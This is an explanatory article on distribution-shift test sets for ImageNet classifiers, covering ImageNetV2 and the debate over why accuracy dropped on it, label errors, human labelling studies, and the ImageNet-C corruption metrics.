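# Distribution-shift test sets for image classifiers and the limits of small test sets

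## How image classifiers are tested and what a distribution shift is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and names what it shows, choosing from a fixed list of classes such as "strawberry" or "container ship". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from examples. The network receives the picture as a grid of numbers, the colour values of its pixels, and computes one score for each class. A last step, called softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. If s_k is the score of class k and there are K classes, the share of class k is

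p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K)).

The classifier predicts the class with the largest share, and researchers usually call that share the classifier's confidence. A classifier can only choose from its list of classes, so one with 1,000 classes will assign one of them even to a picture that belongs to none.

### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

The classes and pictures usually come from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs sorted by the nouns of WordNet, a database of English words. In practice, "ImageNet" mostly means a smaller selection that the organisers of a yearly recognition contest put together from 2010 on. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe the process in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The organisers picked 1,000 classes, none of which contains another. They queried Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and other image search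 engines with the name and synonyms of each class, in English and several other languages. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at each candidate picture next to a definition of the class and voted on whether it fitted. The organisers kept a picture only if a convincing majority voted for it, and they asked for more votes on classes that people easily confuse, such as Burmese cats, than on easier ones, such as cats.

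The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 for each class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers keep private. The organisers randomly split a single pool of images into the validation and test sets.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's first choice is the correct class. With n test images x_1 to x_n, correct classes y_1 to y_n, and f(x) for the classifier's first choice on image x,

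top-1 accuracy = (number of images i with f(x_i) = y_i) / n.

Error is 100% minus accuracy. Both measures treat a mix-up between two of the list's 120 dog breeds the same as a mix-up between a dog and a container ship. Each image also has only one label, so a picture of a strawberry beside an apple may have "strawberry" as its only correct answer, and a classifier that puts "apple" first is marked wrong. For that reason the contest came to rank its entrants by top-5 error, which counts an image as correct if the right label is among the classifier's five best guesses. Even so, work on distribution shift mostly reports top-1 accuracy.

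### Training, validation and test data

The network learns from labelled images, called training data. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, step by step until its predictions fit the labels. ImageNet, for example, has 1.28 million training photographs.

A hyperparameter is a setting that researchers fix before training. One example is the learning rate, which governs the size of each adjustment to the weights. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, started it at 0.1 and divided it by ten whenever the error stopped falling. Data augmentation is training on altered copies of the training images. He and colleagues, for example, trained on a random square crop of each photograph or its mirror image. The random seed is the number that determines the random choices in a run. Two runs that differ only in their seed start from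 different weights, go through the photographs in a different order and produce somewhat different classifiers.

Researchers use a validation set to choose between classifiers. For example, they might train one with a learning rate of 0.1 and another with 0.01, and keep whichever does better on the validation images. They then use a separate test set for the final measurement of the classifier they kept. That classifier may have won partly because it happened to suit the validation images, so its score on them tends to overstate how good it is.

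ImageNet research departs from this scheme by using the validation set as a test set, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) observe that most papers both developed and tested their models on the same 50,000 validation images, and they use the two terms interchangeably for ImageNet. Using the same images to guide a decade of design choices and to score the results risks adaptive overfitting, in which test accuracy looks too good because researchers chose models or settings by their score on the same test set. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says that a test set stops being a true one as soon as its results have influenced the next model, but that the theoretical worst cases may be too pessimistic. Researchers can find out how much adaptive overfitting has affected ImageNet scores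 only by using new images.

A classifier's score on 50,000 old photographs is useful because it estimates the classifier's accuracy on all images of that kind, which nobody can measure. The estimate is accurate, up to some sampling error, if the test images are a random draw from the same source and nobody used them to choose the classifier. Distribution shift concerns the first condition, and adaptive overfitting breaks the second.

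### ResNets, vision transformers and CLIP

Most classifiers in this field belong to a few families. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, so its layers slide small filters across the picture. It has 50 layers, with shortcut connections that add the input of a few layers to their output. Kaiming He and colleagues devised these connections because very deep networks were hard to train without them, and the 50-layer version has been a common baseline since.

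A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels each, and processes the sequence of patches much as a language model processes a sequence of words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, gave it far fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network has. It therefore needs a great deal of data to learn well how the parts of a picture relate.

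CLIP-style models learn from pictures and captions found on the web. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million such pairs and trained an image network and a text network together to match each picture with its caption. To classify a picture, the model compares it with the written names of the classes and picks the closest, so it can be tested on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's training images.

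These families overlap. CLIP is a training method, and Radford and colleagues used it with both ResNets and vision transformers as the image network. Many large models are also pre-trained on a huge dataset and then fine-tuned, which means trained for a shorter time on the task at hand. When a CLIP-style vision transformer beats a ResNet-50 on a test, the two models differ in both network design and training data, so we cannot tell from their scores how much each difference contributed.

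### What shifts in a distribution shift

Write X for an image and Y for its correct class. P(X) is the distribution of images, that is, how often each sort of picture turns up. P(Y|X) is the distribution of the correct class once the picture is given; for a clear photograph of a single object it puts nearly all its weight on one class. In a distribution shift of the kind that matters for these test sets, the pictures change and the right answers to them do not:

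P_test(X) ≠ P_train(X), but P_test(Y|X) = P_train(Y|X).

Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it in cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the training data contained no cartoons. Images from the same source as the training images are called in-distribution, and images from a different source are called out-of-distribution, or OOD.

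The condition on P(Y|X) is needed because the problem has no solution without it. The same textbook gives the example of pictures that stay the same while the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. No classifier could detect the swap from the pictures, let alone adapt to it. Milder changes in labels do occur. For example, the names for soft drinks vary across the United States. The textbook calls this kind of change concept shift, and a classifier's failure under it is little evidence of how well it recognizes images.

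*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-O, a test set of images from classes the classifier has not learned. For example, ImageNet has a class for triceratops but none for Tyrannosaurus rex, so the classifier has no correct label for a picture of a T. rex. The best it can do is show low confidence, and the test measures whether it does. This task is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Test sets for accuracy under shift, by contrast, contain only objects from classes the classifier has learned, and it should label them correctly.

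Papers define "semantic shift" differently. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines it as a change in P(Y), the mix of classes, and connects it with unseen classes. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, use it for concept and label shifts together. Both papers contrast it with covariate shift, which they define the same way.

Researchers also can't check the formula directly, because nobody can write down P(X) for photographs on Flickr. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution in their own work has no precise definition, and that any of the many small decisions involved in building a dataset may shift it. Whether an image is OOD also depends on the training data. Li and colleagues point out that collections scraped from the web already contain many blurred and noisy pictures, so a blurred photograph may be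 OOD for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet but ordinary for a CLIP-style model.

People have to check the images to make sure the condition on P(Y|X) holds. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) concentrated on test sets whose labels had been reviewed by people, reasoning that an ideal classifier should then do about as well on the shifted images as on the standard ones. If the labels are wrong, or a distortion has made the images unrecognisable, a low score may not be the classifier's fault.

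### The cow on the beach

A stock example of why a change of pictures matters comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona gave a commercial recognition service three photographs of cows. For cows on an alpine pasture, the top labels included "cow". For a cow on a beach, they included water and seashore but no animal. For the third picture, also by the sea, the closest label was "mammal". Three hand-picked photographs are weak evidence, but the paper's main experiment is more careful. It uses camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals, so the background at each site hardly changes. Classifiers trained on pictures from some sites did worse at recognising the same species at other sites in the same region.

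The likely explanation is that most cows in training photographs stand on grass, so a network that learns to detect pasture will get most cows right. Pasture is a spurious cue, meaning a feature that goes along with a class in the training images but isn't part of what defines the class. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) calls such features correlated and reserves "spurious" for cases where they lead to an error, as when a classifier answers "ski" for a picture that has a ski mask and mountains but no skis.

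An ordinary test set will not expose the problem, since its cows stand on grass too. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All three rules give the same answers on new images with the same arrangement, so accuracy on those images is the same whichever rule the network has learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to other positions, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had learned position. They note that the design of a convolutional network would have prevented this shortcut.

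A classifier can reasonably use backgrounds, since grass is evidence for cows. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but Geirhos and colleagues add that human judgements suffer much less than classifiers' do when the context is missing. They also say that the people who set the task decide which rule counts as the intended one. The makers of a shifted test set make such a decision when they choose which changes should not affect a good classifier.

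### Four ways to build a shifted test set

Researchers build distribution-shift test sets in four ways. The first is to repeat the original collection procedure on new photographs. Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNetV2, following ImageNet's procedure with other Flickr photographs from about the same period. They tried to avoid a shift, so any that exists is accidental. The second is to apply corruptions such as noise or blur to existing photographs with a program, as in ImageNet-C and LAION-C. The makers then know exactly what changed, and each picture keeps the label of the original. The third is to collect images in another style. ImageNet-R consists of renditions, which are depictions of an object other than ordinary photographs of it, such as paintings and toys. The fourth is to keep only images that a model misclassifies, which is known as adversarial filtering. For ImageNet-A,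 Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded large numbers of photographs and removed those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. The contents of such a test set depend on the model used to filter it.

Taori and colleagues call a shift synthetic if it comes from modifying existing images to test robustness, and natural if the images are unmodified. By this definition, ImageNet-C and LAION-C are synthetic and the other three are natural, since even adversarial filtering leaves the images unmodified.

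Suppose now that a classifier scores lower on one of these test sets than on ImageNet's validation images. What does the drop mean? Recht and colleagues take it apart as follows. Let M_old and M_new be the classifier's measured errors on the old and new test sets, and T_old and T_new the errors it would make on all images of the old and new kinds. Then

M_new − M_old = (M_new − T_new) + (T_new − T_old) + (T_old − M_old).

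The term M_new − T_new is sampling error, and T_new − T_old is the effect of the shift itself. T_old − M_old reflects how much the old score overstated the classifier's accuracy, and it grows in size if researchers tuned their models on the old test images. An experiment with one classifier measures only the sum of the three terms. Even if T_new − T_old could be isolated, its cause would be unclear. The classifier may have relied on spurious cues that fail on the new images, or the new images may be harder for people too.

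A new training method that beats an old one by a percentage point on a shifted test set may not be better. The gain may instead come from a lucky random seed, a test set that happens to suit the method, or trying thirty settings and reporting only the best. Shifted test sets are often much smaller than ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images (ImageNet-A has 7,500), so chance can affect the result more.

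## ImageNetV2, a repeat of the ImageNet test set

Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 to find out whether a decade of tuning on the same 50,000 photographs had inflated ImageNet scores. They collected new photographs using ImageNet's original collection method, then ran existing classifiers on both sets. The classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. If the old scores had not been inflated and the new set had closely matched the old one, the two accuracies should have agreed to within about a point. Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the drop since.

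### Collecting the new photographs

Recht and colleagues searched Flickr for pictures from about the same period as ImageNet's, because some objects, such as mobile phones, have changed a lot in appearance.

As with ImageNet, workers on Mechanical Turk then checked the search results. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures for one class and ticked those that contained the object. The instructions were to ignore clutter and other objects, and to leave out drawings and paintings. At least ten workers looked at each grid. A picture's selection frequency is the share of these workers who ticked it. For example, if eight of ten workers ticked a candidate for "throne", its selection frequency is 0.8.

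Every grid also included a few of ImageNet's old validation images, so Recht and colleagues could measure selection frequencies for old and new images under the same conditions. The old images had an average selection frequency of 0.71. The researchers drew three test sets from the new candidates, each with ten images per class and 10,000 in total, and removed incorrect images from all three by hand.

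| Version | Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy from the old set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | same spread of selection frequencies as the old images of the class | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | the ten highest selection frequencies in the class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

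"ImageNetV2" on its own means MatchedFrequency, the version closest to the validation set. For example, if 40% of the validation set's goldfish pictures had selection frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that range.

All three versions come from the same pool of candidate images, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the easiest and the hardest. That gap is about as large as the accuracy range across all the convolutional networks in the study that came after AlexNet (2012). Pictures that workers tick less often are evidently harder for classifiers. Recht and colleagues did not establish why, but they suggest small objects, colour filters and unusual poses as possible reasons.

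Recht and colleagues also made CIFAR-10.1, a smaller companion set for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a benchmark from 2009 with 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, drawn from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million web pictures sorted by keyword. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 picture back to its keyword and chose 2,000 new pictures with the same keyword proportions. The keywords matter because they can be much narrower than the class name. For example, the most common keyword in the "airplane" class is "stealth bomber".

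### Lower scores in the same order

AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% on the original test set to 44.0% on ImageNetV2. A 152-layer ResNet fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the best model in the study fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop that Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. On CIFAR-10.1, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, and the best classifiers had the smallest drops.

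The order of the classifiers hardly changed. AlexNet came 64th on both ImageNet sets, and the best model on the old set came third on the new one. A straight line describes the relation well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points (ImageNet)

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points (CIFAR-10).

Both slopes are above one, so a gain in accuracy on the old images came with a slightly larger gain on the new ones. From AlexNet to the best model, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet images and by 28.2 points on the new ones.

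### Why the pattern speaks against adaptive overfitting

Sampling error is far too small to explain the 11-point drop. With 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval (a range built to contain the true accuracy in 95% of cases) extends at most about 1 point either way.

Recht and colleagues compared many classifiers of different ages to tell whether the drop in accuracy came from adaptive overfitting or a shift in the images. Later classifiers came from more rounds of tuning on the old test images, so adaptive overfitting should have inflated their scores more. Suppose an early classifier scores 60% on the old images but would score 58% without overfitting, while a later one scores 80% but would score only 70%. On fresh images, the later classifier's lead would shrink from 20 points to 12, and a line plotting new accuracy against old accuracy would have a slope of 0.6. Severe overfitting would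 also change the ranking, because some classifiers would rank highly only because of tuning. The actual slopes are above one and the ranking held, so the drop more likely comes from a shift towards harder images.

Why would harder images produce a slope above one? Recht and colleagues offer a simple model. Give each classifier a skill s, and let the difficulty of the images follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier's accuracy is then

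accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the number inside Φ falls by the same amount for every classifier. In percentage points, however, the drop is smaller for classifiers near 100%, where the curve flattens. A fall of 0.35, for instance, takes a classifier from 60% to 46%, another from 80% to 69%, and a third from 95% to 90%.

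The published scores fit this model fairly well. On CIFAR-10, a classifier of an older type than convolutional networks dropped 12.5 points, from 85.6% to 73.1%, and the best network dropped 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%. On the scale inside Φ, both drops are 0.45. The slope above one is therefore weak evidence that newer classifiers cope better with the shift, since a uniform increase in difficulty would also produce it. On ImageNet, the drop on the same scale is 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for the best model. Either a slightly wider spread of difficulty in the new set or a little adaptive overfitting could explain that small difference. Recht and colleagues present the model as an illustration and do not claim that it is the true explanation.

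The difference between the old and new test sets is hard to detect. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell old CIFAR-10 test images from new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding half of the new images to the training data raised one network's accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to at most 85.4%.

The argument does not rule out one form of adaptive overfitting, in which tuning inflated every classifier's old score by the same number of points, because this would produce the same line. Recht and colleagues say that testing for it would probably require images drawn from exactly the same distribution as the old test set. ImageNet's makers could have provided such images by holding back part of the original collection, but Recht and colleagues don't know of any such held-out set.

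### The objection from noisy votes

MatchedFrequency was meant to be as difficult as the old validation set, to the extent that selection frequency measures difficulty. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that the matching failed because ten votes give a noisy estimate of an image's selection frequency.

An invented example with only two kinds of picture, clear and doubtful, shows how. Each worker ticks a clear picture with probability 0.9 and a doubtful one with probability 0.6. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their images, so in this example 90% of the old images are clear, compared with 30% of the unfiltered Flickr pool. Suppose we take 1,000 pictures from each source, show each picture to ten workers, and look at those with exactly eight ticks. A clear picture gets eight ticks with probability 0.194, and a doubtful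 one with probability 0.121.

- Of the 1,000 old images, about 174 clear and 12 doubtful ones get eight ticks, so 6% of this group are doubtful.
- Of the 1,000 Flickr pictures, about 58 clear and 85 doubtful ones get eight ticks, so 59% of this group are doubtful.

Replacing an old image with a Flickr picture that has the same eight ticks is unfair, because the replacement is usually a doubtful picture that got its eight ticks by chance. A classifier that gets 80% of clear pictures and 50% of doubtful ones right will score 78% on the old group and 62% on the Flickr group. More votes reduce the problem. With 32 ticks from 40 workers, which is still a selection frequency of 0.8, the doubtful share of the Flickr group falls to 26%.

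Looking at the same votes again cannot reveal the error, because the pictures were matched on those votes. Engstrom and colleagues compare it to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as two-headed coins, and only more flips could distinguish them.

Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected fresh votes from 40 workers per image. The old images now averaged a selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas the new set had been 2 points ahead in the original votes. Both averages are higher than in the first study, probably because only workers with a good record could take part. That restriction can't easily explain the reversal, since the workers did not know which set a picture came from. The original votes also show the bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five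 of the ten votes, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated the drop on new images that truly match the old ones. They reweighted the ImageNetV2 images so that their selection frequencies, as measured by the 40 workers, had the same distribution as those of the old images. This cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes are still noisy, so they tried two ways of removing the remaining bias. The jackknife, a standard statistical method, recomputes the estimate with one worker left out at a time and uses the change to correct for the limited number of workers. It reduced the estimate to 4.6 points. The other method treated the votes as random draws and fitted curves for the true selection frequencies and for accuracy at each frequency. It gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

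Even the 3.6 points may be too high, because the correction ignores that some workers tick images more readily than others. The old images had also passed two rounds of voting, held years apart with workers who may have judged by somewhat different standards, while the new images had passed only one.

Recht and colleagues had already attributed the drop to harder images, and Engstrom and colleagues explain how those images got into the new test set. Classifiers still do badly on them. However, the correction somewhat weakens the case against adaptive overfitting, because the corrected slope is 1.01 with an uncertainty of 0.09, so it is no longer clearly above one and could be slightly below. Gains on the old images still carry over almost in full, so any adaptive overfitting is mild at most.

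### People do equally well on both sets

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested whether the new images are harder for people. They had five people, all of whom co-wrote the paper, label 1,000 images from each set.

They first had to deal with images that have more than one right answer. For each of about 40,000 images, three of the labellers reviewed every class that any of 72 models had ranked first and marked it right or wrong. Multi-label accuracy then counts a prediction as correct if it matches any of the right answers for the image.

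All five then trained on other ImageNet validation images, with special exercises for dogs, monkeys and other difficult groups. In the test, they saw the 2,000 images in random order and spent a median of 26 seconds on each. They could consult a guide they had written and 100 training images per class.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
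| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes, the best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Human A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Human B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Human C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Human D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Human E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

The FixRes model was trained on a billion Instagram pictures, but its accuracy still dropped by almost 6 points on ImageNetV2. Human D started from nearly the same accuracy and dropped by less than one point, so people's high scores on the old set can't explain their smaller drops. The difference between people and models is largest for inanimate objects, where the labellers did not have to tell dog breeds apart. On these images in ImageNetV2, the best labeller got 99.8% and the best model 89.1%.

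The study shows that unreadable pictures and arbitrary labels do not fully explain the drop, because people labelled the new images as accurately as the old ones while the models did worse. Recht and colleagues found a similar result in a small human experiment on CIFAR-10. Nine graduate students labelled the images that most models got wrong, and did about as well on the new ones as on the old.

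It's less clear how far the result extends to other people. Three of the five labellers had seen the test images while reviewing the models' answers. They avoided the data for six months to forget the images, and the two labellers who had never seen them show the same pattern. But all five were experts with time and reference pictures. The Mechanical Turk workers in Engstrom and colleagues' experiment ticked the new images less often. Perhaps recognising the new images takes more care, which trained labellers can give but hurried workers often don't. With 1,000 images per set, each labeller's drop is uncertain by about 2 points either way, so a small human drop remains possible.

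### Wrong labels and pictures with several objects

ImageNetV2 was designed to repeat ImageNet's procedure, so it also repeats ImageNet's labelling habits. A classifier that has learned those habits will score higher on both sets, and comparing the two won't reveal this. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found signs that classifiers had learned them. They collected new human labels for the ImageNet validation set, known as ReaL, and the gains of then-recent classifiers were substantially smaller on these than on the original labels.

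In a more thorough relabelling, described in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators drew a box around every prominent object in each validation image. About 12% of the original labels are wrong, a third of the images show objects of several classes, and 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. Of the 48,114 images that do show one, 4,150 have a wrong label, so a classifier that always named something in the picture could score at most 91.4% on the original labels of these images. EVA-02, a large vision transformer, scores 91.3% even though it misses about 3% of the images whose labels are right, so it must match many of the wrong labels. When the new labels replace the old, GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rises from 72.5% to 77.6%, whereas EVA-02 gains almost nothing.

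Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, think label problems also explain most of the drop on ImageNetV2. They compared 315 models, whose top-1 accuracy dropped by roughly 6 to 14 points. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 models it was below 1. They attribute this to pictures with several valid labels, which make up about 48% of ImageNetV2 in their data but only 16% of the original set.

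Much of that contrast may come from the annotators, because different teams labeled the two sets. The labels for the old set are Beyer and colleagues' ReaL labels. Those for ImageNetV2 come from Anzaku and colleagues' *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), in which fourteen people chose among labels that EVA-02 had proposed and five more experienced annotators revised the disputed images. A team that accepts more labels per image makes its set easier. Shankar and colleagues provide the better comparison because they had the same people label both sets. Anzaku and colleagues report that these annotators found several valid labels on 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new. With those labels, the models' accuracy still dropped by 5 to 8 points. However, as Anzaku and colleagues rightly note, Shankar and colleagues do not say which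 of the three versions of ImageNetV2 they sampled.

The evidence on plainly wrong labels is mixed. Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which two strong models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, give the same answer. That answer contradicts the given label on 11.2% of such images in ImageNetV2 and the corrected label on 4.7% of such images in the old test set. From the difference, they infer that at least 436 of the 10,000 new images have wrong labels. This assumes that the two models are no more likely to make the same mistake on the new images than on the old ones, which is doubtful if the new images are harder.

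*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses human labels instead. In ImageNetV2, 11.9% of the labels are wrong according to the relabelling that Anzaku and colleagues used. In the original test set, 11.1% are wrong according to Volkov and colleagues' labels and 15.7% according to ReaL, whose procedure is closer to the one used for ImageNetV2. Wrong labels are therefore probably about as common in both sets, and they can't explain much of the drop. They are much more common among the hardest images. All 66 of Guo's ImageNet-trained classifiers got the same 726 ImageNetV2 images wrong, and two thirds of those images have a wrong label.

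Guo also tested 36 models trained on far more than ImageNet's photographs, 22 of them CLIP-style. Scored against each set's original labels, they average 79% on the old images and 72% on ImageNetV2. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted in 2019 would have predicted about 67.5% on ImageNetV2. Researchers call the gain over this prediction effective robustness. The models still score 7 points lower on ImageNetV2, although it was meant to match the original test set.

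## ImageNet-C and LAION-C, test sets made by distorting photographs

A program that distorts existing photographs specifies the change exactly, whereas researchers still disagree about what changed between ImageNet's old test photographs and the new ones in ImageNetV2. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C with such a program in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It became the standard test of how noise, blur and similar defects affect classifiers. Six years later, Li and colleagues built LAION-C because they thought that the web pictures used to train models already contained most of those defects.

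### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images and chose ones that cameras, weather and file formats commonly cause.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (from bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
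| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation (stretching or squeezing small regions), pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severity levels, from barely noticeable to extreme. That makes 75 versions of each of the 50,000 images, or 3.75 million pictures. The program adds random variation where possible, so the fog differs from picture to picture.

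A high score means little if the classifier has trained on the same corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage such training and ask researchers to declare it. They allow other training data and other distortions. They also supply four extra corruptions for choosing between settings: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation.

The published pictures are lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression artefacts. This affects comparisons between papers because, according to *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), classifiers do better when a program corrupts the pictures in memory than on the published files.

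### Corruption error and its relative version

Ideally, a measure of robustness would weight each corruption by how often it occurs in practice. If P_C stands for those frequencies, Hendrycks and Dietterich define the corruption robustness of a classifier f as

the average, over corruptions c drawn from P_C, of P(f(c(x)) = y),

which is the chance that f labels a corrupted picture correctly. Nobody knows these frequencies, so ImageNet-C gives all 15 corruptions equal weight. Some corruptions are much harder than others, however. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, the convolutional network from 2012.

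Let E_s,c(f) be the top-1 error of classifier f on corruption c at severity s, and E_clean(f) its error on the undistorted images. The corruption error (CE) is

CE_c(f) = [E_1,c(f) + … + E_5,c(f)] / [E_1,c(AlexNet) + … + E_5,c(AlexNet)].

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

A classifier can get a low mCE just by being more accurate on all images, distorted or not. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts the clean error first:

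relative CE_c(f) = [sum over s of (E_s,c(f) − E_clean(f))] / [sum over s of (E_s,c(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet))].

AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean images and, averaged over the five severities, 60.7% of JPEG-compressed ones. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% and about 46.7%. Its corruption error for JPEG compression is 46.7 / 60.7, or 77%, so it handles compressed images better than AlexNet does. But compression raises ResNet-50's error by 22.8 points and AlexNet's by only 17.2, so ResNet-50's relative corruption error is about 1.3, or 132% in the published results. Brightness changes raise ResNet-50's error by less than AlexNet's, giving ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 62%.

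| Classifier | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 123.3% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter while the relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness to corruptions barely changed over those years, and that newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they did better on all images. The last three networks in the table are exceptions. For example, ResNeXt-101's clean error is only 3 points below ResNet-50's, but its relative mCE is 25 points lower.

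The relative measure somewhat penalizes accurate classifiers, because they have more accuracy to lose. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet gets 11% of its answers right and ResNet-50 gets 29%, but ResNet-50's relative corruption error is 104% because its accuracy was higher without the noise. On the bell-curve scale that Recht and colleagues used for ImageNetV2, Gaussian noise lowers AlexNet's accuracy by 1.37 and ResNet-50's by 1.26, while JPEG compression lowers them by 0.44 and 0.63. These figures are rough because they come from averages over five severities, but they also show no consistent improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

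The relative mCE also depends on the choice of AlexNet as the reference model. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by 17.2 points and impulse noise raises it by 48.8, so an extra point of error on compressed pictures adds almost three times as much to the relative mCE as an extra point on pictures with impulse noise. VGG-11's poor result is due in large part to elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression, the three corruptions on which its relative errors exceed 150%. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, object to any scaling by a reference model because the resulting scale reflects the quirks of one network.

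### Augmentations that resemble the test

Data augmentation greatly reduces errors on ImageNet-C. AugMix, for example, combines several simple alterations of a photograph, and Patch Gaussian adds noise in square patches. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) doubt that these gains show general robustness, because even though researchers remove the tested corruptions from their augmentations before training, the remaining augmentations can closely resemble them.

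In a small experiment, classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 with different augmentations, none of which was motion blur, and then tested on motion-blurred pictures. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces something that looks like blur, and classifiers trained with such geometric changes did much better than one trained on clean pictures. Training with colour changes brought no gain.

To measure resemblance in general, Mintun and colleagues use a trained network's features, the numbers in its last hidden layer. They describe an alteration t by its average effect on them:

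g(t) = average over images x of [features of t(x) − features of x].

They then draw 100,000 random samples from an augmentation method and find the one closest to the corruption's average effect:

distance = minimum over samples a of ‖g(a) − average of g(c)‖.

They take the closest sample because a classifier seems to need only a few similar examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

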